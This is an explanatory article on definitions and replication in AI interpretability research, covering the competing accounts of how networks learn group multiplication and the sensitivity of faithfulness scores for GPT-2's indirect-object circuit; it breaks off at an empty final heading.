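# Shared definitions and independent replication in AI interpretability research

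## What interpretability research studies, and what its own name means

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, by making small corrections over many examples. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but not how the finished network recognises a face or completes a sentence, and they usually don't know how it does so. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

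Researchers in this field often use one word for different things. Suppose a team claims that a network "represents" the country a question is about. A second team can check the claim only if it knows what would count as representing a country and can either obtain the same network, data and code or build its own. Disputes between 2022 and 2026 have been about both conditions.

### How a transformer computes

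Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first exchanges each token for a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position: a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If x is the stream at one position, then a standard layer does the following, leaving aside some rescaling:

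x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (the sum of the neurons' outputs)

The next layer starts from x″.

Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a set of weights, adding up to one, over that position and the earlier ones. It then takes the weighted average of a transformed version of the vectors at those positions and adds the result to the stream. A neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the sum through a fixed function, which in the simplest case turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into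 probabilities.

Anyone who holds the weights can compute all of this exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard it as the field's central oddity that researchers know every multiplication to any precision and still do not understand the whole. They lack a shorter description that gives the steps of a method. In a well-known example, a language model given the sequence "ABABA" predicts "B". Instead of a very long list of sums, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give an explanation that fits in one sentence: attention heads called induction heads look for an earlier "A" and work together with other heads that attend to the token after it.

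### Reading and intervening

Researchers look for such descriptions in two basic ways. They read internal values by running the network on many inputs, recording the activations, and looking for a relation between the activations and some property of the input. Often they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone. They also intervene, changing an internal value during a run to see how the output changes.

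A toy case with invented numbers shows why reading is not enough. Take a network that completes "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and suppose that only two of its neurons, with activations a and b, differ between the two prompts. Let D be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", and let

D = 2a + 0b − 3.

On the French prompt, a = 3 and b = 3, so D = 3, which makes "Paris" about twenty times as probable as "Rome" (e³ ≈ 20). On the Italian prompt, both activations are 0, so D = −3 and the odds are reversed. A probe on either neuron identifies the country every time, so reading the activations gives no reason to prefer one neuron to the other.

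On the French prompt, setting b to 0 leaves D at 3, but setting a to 0 lowers D to −3, and the network answers "Rome". Researchers call this kind of deletion ablation. They can also replace a value, which is called activation patching. If they run the Italian prompt but insert the value a = 3 recorded on the French one, D rises to 3 and the network names Paris as the capital of Italy. Researchers can also add to a value. On the Italian prompt, adding 1 to a gives D = −1 and leaves the answer unchanged, while adding 2 gives D = 1 and changes the answer to "Paris". Both neurons carry information about the country, but the network uses only a to choose the city.

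In real networks, thousands of neurons feed into later layers, where other parts may make up for a deleted neuron. Zero may also be a value that the neuron never takes in ordinary use. If so, the output may collapse more because the value is unusual than because the neuron is important.

### Operational definitions

Two researchers could agree on every number above and still disagree about whether the neuron with activation b "represents" the country. They need an operational definition, one that gives a procedure anyone can use to decide whether the term applies.

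The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a definition of "representation" in 2023, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt in paraphrase. Under this definition, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria. The first is information, which means a probe can recover the property from the activations. The second is use, which means removing that information makes the network worse at its task. The third is misrepresentation, which means patching the information into a run where it does not belong makes the network more likely to treat the input as having the property. The neuron with activation a meets all three criteria. Its companion meets only the information criterion, so it does not represent the country, however well a probe can recover the country from it.

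The information criterion requires a "sufficiently high" statistical dependence but gives no threshold, so two laboratories using different thresholds could reach opposite conclusions about the same network. Other terms are even less settled. "Feature", the usual word for the basic unit of what a network represents, has several competing definitions.

### Three ways to repeat a study

"Replication" is itself a word that covers different activities, and they support different conclusions.

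A re-run repeats a study with the original code, data and model. If the numbers match, they follow from the published procedure. A match doesn't show that the procedure is sound, since a programming error will produce the same wrong number every time. If the numbers differ, either the original report was wrong or the published materials lack something that mattered, such as a setting or a random seed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that observations in this field are exact and experiments perfectly reproducible, unlike in physics. That is right in principle, but it helps only people who have the weights and the code. Mismatches also occur in practice. In one case in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an AI research agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit, but all three repeat evaluations gave 0.72.

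In a reimplementation, researchers use the same model but write new code. If they get the same result, a programming error is unlikely to have caused it, and the written description was complete enough to follow. A different result is harder to interpret. Either program may contain an error, or the two teams may have made different choices about something the description left out, and often the only way to find out is to compare the two programs.

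A transfer test applies the study's procedure to a different model. Success shows that the finding holds for more than one network. Failure limits how far the result reaches, though it may still be true of the original network. A finding can fail to transfer even between similar models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed how Pythia-14M, a very small language model, learns to settle the meaning of ambiguous words, and repeated the experiments on copies of the model trained from other random starting points. The ability developed in much the same way in every copy, but the layer that held the key attention heads varied. The finding therefore transfers if it is worded as a claim about how models of this kind learn to disambiguate, but not if it names the layer.

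Tests of this sort are rarer than they should be, partly because researchers lack suitable models to run them on. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most models have no versions available from other seeds or intermediate training stages, with the Pythia and OLMo 2 families among the exceptions. It adds that the available models were mostly built for particular research or commercial purposes, so they are not a representative sample of possible models.

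### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Much of the research described so far goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability, and researchers do not agree on what the adjective means. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses:

1. In the narrow technical sense, it applies to research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of the values between input and output.
2. In the broad technical sense, it applies to any research that describes a model's internals.
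3. In the narrow cultural sense, it applies to any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it applies to all research on AI interpretability, especially on language models.

A probe that reads the country from the two toy neurons, with no intervention, is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical one. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained it. Under Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule for that sense, a paper belongs to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the AI alignment community around it, and to the older language-research community if they have close ties there. The rule is fairly usable, more so than many technical definitions in the field, but it classifies papers by their authors' careers and doesn't help in judging a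 result.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers known as the Circuits thread. The posts were about image recognition, where interpretability at the time mostly meant saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels with the greatest influence on a network's answer. Doubts about saliency maps were growing, and Olah wanted a name that set the analysis of circuits apart from them. Some of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language. That year they defined their work by comparing it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison caught on, but it does not specify which methods are acceptable, and many later researchers took it to cover any inspection of a network's internals,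 causal or otherwise.

Researchers in natural language processing had published analyses of their own networks since about 2016, had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and already used probes, studies of single neurons and causal interventions when the newcomers turned to language models. The newcomers came mostly from outside that field, often because they feared that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider alignment community opposed publication altogether because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers did not know that the newcomers' community existed, and when its papers began to reach academic conferences, they complained in public that it was reinventing their tools.

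By then the technical boundary had become hard to draw. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, wrote a guide in 2022 that classified activation patching as mechanistic. The guide credited the technique to a paper on editing a language model, but classified that paper as non-mechanistic. (Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.) Gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distance circuit analysis from, has since returned as an ordinary mechanistic tool. Meanwhile the new community had grants, students and public attention, and researchers who had been in the field longer began to adopt its label for work they were already doing, which gave the label its broad cultural sense.

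Researchers disagree about how widely the label "mechanistic" has spread. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), academia has not broadly adopted it. A year later, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, wrote that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term. Some counts support the later view. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify conference papers by what they claim to be about. About 27 per cent of the interpretability papers at ACL 2025, a main venue of the older natural-language-processing community, claimed to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability. But the community still shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

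### An attempt at a strict definition

Several researchers have tried to restore a technical meaning to the term. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for work on the mechanisms behind generalisation, meaning how a model solves a whole class of problems rather than why it made one particular decision. The paper describes this work as reverse engineering in three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them.

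Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and give conditions that a single explanation must meet. It has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network, the function that turns text into probabilities for the next token. It excludes the surrounding software, such as the rule that picks a token from those probabilities and any tools the system can call. An explanation of a chatbot's behaviour based on its written reasoning is system-level.

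An explanation is "ontic" if the things it names exist. Suppose someone says a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation has the form of a causal chain, but it is not ontic because there is no aether.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. Several familiar kinds of explanation leave steps out. Shark attacks predict ice cream sales but do not cause them. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives its purpose but leaves out the chambers and valves. The law "all metals expand when heated" covers a hot metal rod but does not show how the expansion happens. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average.

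A companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes falsifiable explanations as yielding predictions that a test could prove wrong. It also proposes "explanatory virtues" for choosing among explanations that qualify.

The definition excludes the analysis of written reasoning and the search for human concepts inside networks, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that they mean no criticism of such work. It may also exclude work that practising researchers would want to include. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar demand, for a complete causal path from input to output, and observe that it would exclude most early work in the field. Taken literally, the definition's condition of no gaps would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, because they are only one part of such a path. A full account would also have to explain how the network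 recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting one.

The ontic condition raises a different problem because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, nobody has a direct test for whether a feature inside a network is real. They answer with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that if an explanation predicts the activations at layer after layer, and those activations meet Harding's criteria under intervention, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the explanation to be far from the truth. This is reasonable, but in practice it replaces the question of what is real with the question of what predicts well, and it doesn't help choose between two incompatible explanations that both seem to predict well.

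### What surveys show about the vocabulary

Researchers also use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a paper that proposes a common framework for explanation methods, finds that some authors distinguish the two sharply while others treat them as the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models designed to be simple enough for a person to follow, and use "explainability" for every method of explaining an opaque model after training. Under this usage, mechanistic interpretability is a kind of explainability, not interpretability.

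Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 people who work with such methods what they take "explainability" and "interpretability" to mean. Seven agreed that the terms are interchangeable. Yet ten connected explainability with accounting for a model's output, and ten connected interpretability with understanding the model's inner workings, so at least two of those seven must also have given "interpretability" a sense of its own. Most participants wanted common definitions.

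For this small study, the researchers contacted 94 experts and held interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. According to the paper's table, ten participants worked in industry and five at universities. The study covered explainable language processing rather than the study of circuits, and the participants mostly used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each word of an input contributed to the output. The team sorted the answers by reflexive thematic analysis, a method whose users do not expect a second researcher to arrive at the same categories. The count of seven is therefore good evidence that the confusion exists, but it is not a reliable estimate of how common it is.

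Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, more about methods than terminology. They received 43 answers and set aside nine from people who used only models interpretable by design. The remaining 34 respondents named 40 distinct methods in six classes of explanation. In the most popular class, feature attribution, 24 mentions were spread over 16 methods. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not checked correctness or had assumed it because the results matched their expectations.

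The paper acknowledges that different tasks may call for different tools, so forty methods among 34 people need not be a sign of disorder. The respondents also do not represent the field studied here. About 71 per cent were academics, and only four people had used mechanistic interpretability. The paper does not describe how it recruited them, and it warns that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. It mainly criticises methods presented as helpful to users, not research on model internals for scientific understanding.

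A survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues addresses definitions more directly. They selected 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. About 77 per cent of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, but only 11 per cent claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. The team checked only 25 of the more than ten thousand answers by hand, and agreed with 88 per cent of those. The 11 per cent figure may well understate how many papers define their goal clearly enough for someone else to test, because a researcher can state a testable procedure without mathematics.

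## Three explanations of the same small network: group multiplication

Between 2023 and 2024, three teams trained small networks on group multiplication and published three different accounts of how the networks solve it. Conditions strongly favored agreement, since the networks have a single layer of neurons, mathematicians understand the task completely, and a researcher can run a network on every possible input in a couple of seconds. The first two teams still contradicted each other, and both papers passed peer review.

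### The task

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule has to be associative, one element (the identity) has to leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element a needs an inverse, a⁻¹, that undoes it. The six ways of reordering three objects form the group S3. One leaves the objects where they are, three swap two of them, and two move all three around in a circle. The product ab means doing b first and then a, and it often differs from ba.

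Most of the experiments used S5, the 120 reorderings of five objects. The network receives two of them, a and b, and gives a score to every possible answer c; the c with the highest score is its answer. There are 14,400 pairs of inputs. In the usual setup the network trains on 40 per cent of them, so memory alone will not get it through the rest. Each of its neurons, typically 128, adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and turns a negative sum into zero. Leaving aside a constant for each c,

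activation of neuron i = max(0, Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b))

score of c = the sum over all neurons of Uᵢ(c) × (activation of neuron i)

An explanation has to say what pattern the numbers L, R and U follow, and why that pattern puts ab on top.

### Matrices and traces

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns group elements into matrices and multiplies them. In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For S3, the three objects can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A swap then reflects the triangle, a rotation turns it by 120 or 240 degrees, and each movement has a 2 × 2 matrix. The trace of this matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation.

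On this account, the numbers L and R hold the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply the two matrices to get ρ(ab), and the output weights score each c by the trace of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(abc⁻¹).

Let a and b be two different swaps, so that ab is a rotation. If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and c scores 2. If c is one of the three swaps, abc⁻¹ is also a swap, and c scores 0. If c is the identity or the other rotation, abc⁻¹ is a rotation and c scores −1. The correct answer gets the highest score, as it does for every other choice of a and b.

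The evidence came mainly from one network trained on S5. That group has seven irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones, and the network appeared to use two: the "sign" representation, which assigns +1 or −1 to each reordering, and the "standard" one, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces of these two accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Its input weights were almost entirely combinations of the matrix entries. In the activations of the neurons tied to the standard representation, the entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, compared with 77 per cent for those of ρ(a) and ρ(b), but the network depended on them. Deleting the ρ(ab) part raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from blind guessing. Deleting the parts classed as noise under this explanation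 did no harm and often lowered the loss.

Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis on seven groups and two network designs, with four random starting points each. The explanation passed this transfer test because they found the same algorithm throughout, although the representations it used varied between runs.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup, trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. In S3, the two reorderings that leave the object in place 1 alone, the identity and the swap of places 2 and 3, form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six reorderings into three pairs by where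 the object in place 1 goes, or by which object arrives in place 1 if the fixed element is on the other side.

A neuron can use cosets to test one fact about ab, for instance whether it carries the object in place 1 to place 3. First b carries that object to some place k. Then a carries it on to place 3 only if a fills place 3 from place k. So give the places the values v(1) = 2, v(2) = 0 and v(3) = −2, and let

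L(a) = v(m), where m is the place from which a fills place 3

R(b) = −v(k), where k is the place to which b sends the object in place 1.

The sum is zero exactly when m = k, that is, when ab carries the object from 1 to 3. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with both signs reversed fires in those cases. If either neuron fires, ab does not carry 1 to 3, and the output weights lower the score of every c that does. Nine such tests identify any element of S3, and 25 identify any element of S5.

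For more than 99 per cent of neurons, Stander and colleagues found a subgroup whose cosets explained at least some of the variation in the neuron's input. For most of these neurons, the input had almost no variation within a coset. Deleting the neurons without such a pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also made changes meant to break a coset mechanism. Exchanging the numbers for a and b cut accuracy to 1 per cent, and reversing the sign of one set of numbers cut it to zero. Reversing the signs of both sets had no effect, as the account predicts, because two numbers that cancel still cancel with their signs reversed.

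### The disputed evidence

Stander's team agreed that the scores follow the traces, but gave another reason for it. In S3, for example, the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place is 3 if c is the right answer, 1 if c differs from it by a swap, and 0 if c differs by a rotation. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 or −1, which is exactly the trace. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplied matrices. Stander's team proved that a similar correlation holds more generally. They also regarded the deletion experiments as compatible with both accounts.

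Stander's team could not replicate the other two findings. Except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, they found no evidence that the network stores representation matrices or multiplies them. They did see weights concentrated on particular representations, but interpreted this as a side effect of the cosets. Some of the disagreement is about what "storing a matrix" means. Chughtai's team had tested whether the weights were combinations of the matrix entries, while Stander's team wanted to find the matrices themselves.

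S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the coset account can't be a rewording of the representation account. The output weights also supported the coset account. Neurons that shared a coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while the correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type.

### A common account

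Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Each of the six matrices of S3 rearranges the three arrows that run from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Wu's team call a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute in this way a "ρ-set". Projecting the three arrows onto a suitable line gives values in the ratio 2, 0, −2, which are the values v in the coset neuron above. That neuron therefore fits both descriptions, because its input weights are constant on cosets and are also combinations of matrix entries. Wu's team proved that weights have this projected form exactly when they meet both conditions.

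They also worked out how the neurons fit together. Take a direction d for the line and any two arrows p and q from the ρ-set. The neuron for that pair has, up to scaling,

L(a) = p·ρ(a)d,  R(b) = −d·ρ(b)q,  U(c) = −p·ρ(c)q.

A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of arrows, which makes nine in S3, and all of them use the same d. With the values 2, 0 and −2 and arrows of length 1, the nine neurons give the right answer a score of 4, two of the wrong answers a score of 1, and the other three a score of −2, whatever a and b are. The traces account for 80 per cent of the variance in these scores even though the circuit never computes a trace, so a figure like the 84.8 per cent in the first paper does not prove that a network computes traces.

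Both earlier accounts left gaps. Chughtai's team never explained how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative results to zero could multiply matrices. Stander's team did not say which values the cosets take or what the output weights should be, and many choices that fit their description would make a poor network. The common account also explains a puzzle from the first paper: why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations far more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the representation learned more often and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations of S5, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn the representation.

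A later proof supports the matrix side of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified network that squares its sums and trains on every pair, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs), with L, R and U linked much as in Wu's formulas. The theorem does not establish the coset pattern.

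### Why repeating the experiments would not have settled it

Every network that Wu and colleagues examined has both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Repeating either earlier set of measurements would therefore have reproduced the original finding, which was representations for Chughtai and cosets for Stander. The deletion experiments can't distinguish the two explanations either, because both patterns are in the same weights.

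The interventions look like a stronger test, so Wu's team tried them in a case where the coset account cannot be true. They trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 53, where counting restarts at 0 after 52. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so a network has no cosets to use, and the case serves as a null baseline. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as in S5. Exchanging the two sets of numbers cut accuracy to 4 per cent, reversing one sign cut it to zero, and reversing both left it above 99 per cent.

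When Stander's team changed the neurons to output the absolute value of a negative sum instead of zero, the networks improved. The team thought only the coset account predicted this. But networks that add modulo 53 improved as well. In Wu's circuit, the change doubles every score, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* when calling for review to continue after publication. But more review of the same kind might not have helped. A new experiment, on a group for which one of the accounts had to fail, exposed the weakness of the interventions.

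### Explanations as proofs

Wu's team also wanted to measure how much an explanation accounts for, and took a test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A program called the verifier receives a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A false explanation may lower this bound, but the bound still holds. Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero, and the other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should let a verifier return a high bound with less computation.

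Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking all of the roughly 17 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent. A proof that used some knowledge of the mechanism guaranteed 95 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Even shorter proofs guaranteed 70 per cent or less, because a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Jaburi also worked on the Wu paper.

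For group multiplication, the verifier builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the margin by which the right answer outscores every other answer. In the S3 circuit above, the margin is 3 for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. For any pair where the difference is too small to erase the margin, the real network must give the right answer.

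Wu's team ran this check on 100 networks trained on S5. It took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the time spent finding the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. Inspection showed that 45 networks did not fit the account, because either their neurons used different directions d or some pairs of arrows had no neuron. Among the 55 that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The account also did not fit 48 per cent of networks trained on S4 and 78 per cent of those trained on A5, a group of 60 reorderings of five objects. Wu's team do not fully understand how the networks that do not fit reach their high accuracy, and they learned that the account was incomplete only because the proofs failed.

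The verifier for the coset account guaranteed zero in every case. This is weaker evidence against the account than it looks, because Wu's team had to turn a rival's informal description into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Although a high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, a low one may only mean that the proof was clumsy.

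The method is also hard to extend beyond toy networks, because researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of several layers as sums of items from one learned dictionary. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the resulting bounds were informative for single layers of neurons but vacuous for the whole model.

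## The indirect-object circuit and the measurement of faithfulness

Researchers can't run a language model on every possible input, as they can a toy network, so they usually test an explanation of its behaviour by deleting the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out and checking whether the rest still produces the behaviour. The most-studied case is the explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) of how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model prefers the indirect object to the subject, here "John", in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

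The team treated the model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges carry one part's output to another. They defined a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". This definition is coarser than the one in the 2020 Circuits thread, where the nodes were features, and it gives no criterion for deciding what is responsible.

### Twenty-six attention heads

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Together, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

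| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
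| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if someone deletes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change travel only along chosen connections, and measured the effect on the answer. They then tested what each class of head does. They calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. When they reversed the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on about which name was repeated and where, the model switched its answer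 to "John".

When the team deleted all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads, which had previously contributed little, began to perform the same function. The team guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test the guess.

### Three criteria

The team measured performance by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the other one. The full model averages 3.56. To measure the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. This average still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. They left all the neurons in place, although the model cannot do the task without the neurons after the first layer.

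Under these conditions the circuit's average was 0.46 lower, at 3.10. The team reported faithfulness as this gap, but it is easier to compare as a ratio:

faithfulness = circuit's score ÷ full model's score = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87 per cent.

A high ratio does not show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion of completeness: if someone deletes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, their scores should stay close to each other. The scores stayed close when the team deleted random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the sets that would separate the scores most, it found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. The third criterion, minimality, requires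 that deleting any head affect the score once some set of other heads is gone. Each of the 26 heads passed, though some changed the score by only about 1 per cent.

A simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone does not establish that a circuit is complete. It had about half as many heads as the full circuit, with no backup or negative name movers, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1, which makes it about 97 per cent faithful. It was more faithful than the full circuit, even though it left out heads that the team had good evidence for. Deleting random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

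### What the percentage depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in the same model with their own software. They first compared the procedures that seven earlier papers had used to delete parts of a network, and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit.

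One choice is whether to delete nodes or edges. Wang's circuit specifies which heads read from which, but the original test deleted whole heads, which left every connection between the surviving heads intact, including those outside the circuit. The scores rose substantially when Miller and colleagues deleted individual connections instead. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

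A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which reports similar scores for other circuits, explains that this happens when the parts outside the circuit have the net effect of suppressing the right answer. Such a circuit does the task but leaves out parts that affect how the model does it.

The replacement value matters too. Using a head's output from a single three-name sentence, in place of an average over many, gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Averages over more sentences gave higher scores. The effect was starker in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With average values, deleting the whole model left accuracy at about the 33 per cent expected from guessing. With values taken from a prompt about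 an athlete in a different sport, both the circuit and the fully deleted model scored zero, because the replacements carried information in favour of a wrong answer. (The researchers who had described that circuit were trying to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so the zero does not refute them.)

The original circuit also specifies the tokens at which each head matters. Ignoring these positions consistently lowered the scores. The scores also depended on the wording of the prompts and were higher for sentences that named the subject first.

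The last choice is whether to average the scores across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang's team had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by dividing first. On a few prompts the figure reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero. The original figure of 87 per cent is therefore an average over prompts, and on many of them the circuit does not behave like the model.

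The 87 per cent figure depends on the test as well as the circuit, and another reasonable test could have made the same circuit look much better or worse. This doesn't show that Wang's team was wrong about what the 26 heads do.

### The best circuit depends on the test

Researchers have also developed algorithms that search for circuits automatically, often for the smallest one with a high faithfulness score. If the score depends on the procedure used to measure it, the circuit that the algorithm selects may also depend on that procedure. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers produced by Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights.

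One of these programs reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every string. Replacing the value on this connection with its value from another string therefore changes nothing, and by this test the circuit does not need the connection. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so by that test the circuit needs the connection.

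An earlier paper by Conmy and colleagues tested search programs that replace values with ones from other inputs, but it judged them against the circuit that is correct when values are replaced with zeros. The programs appeared to make mistakes. Miller's team adapted two of the three programs to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that is correct for the programs' own replacement method. All three recovered it perfectly.

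The optimal circuit depends on how activations are replaced as well as on the set of prompts. For the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages from other sentences leaves that part in place and tests only the choice between names. Miller's team also suggest that Wang's team might have found a different algorithm with another procedure, which is plausible but remains a conjecture for GPT-2 small.

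### Comparing circuits with chance

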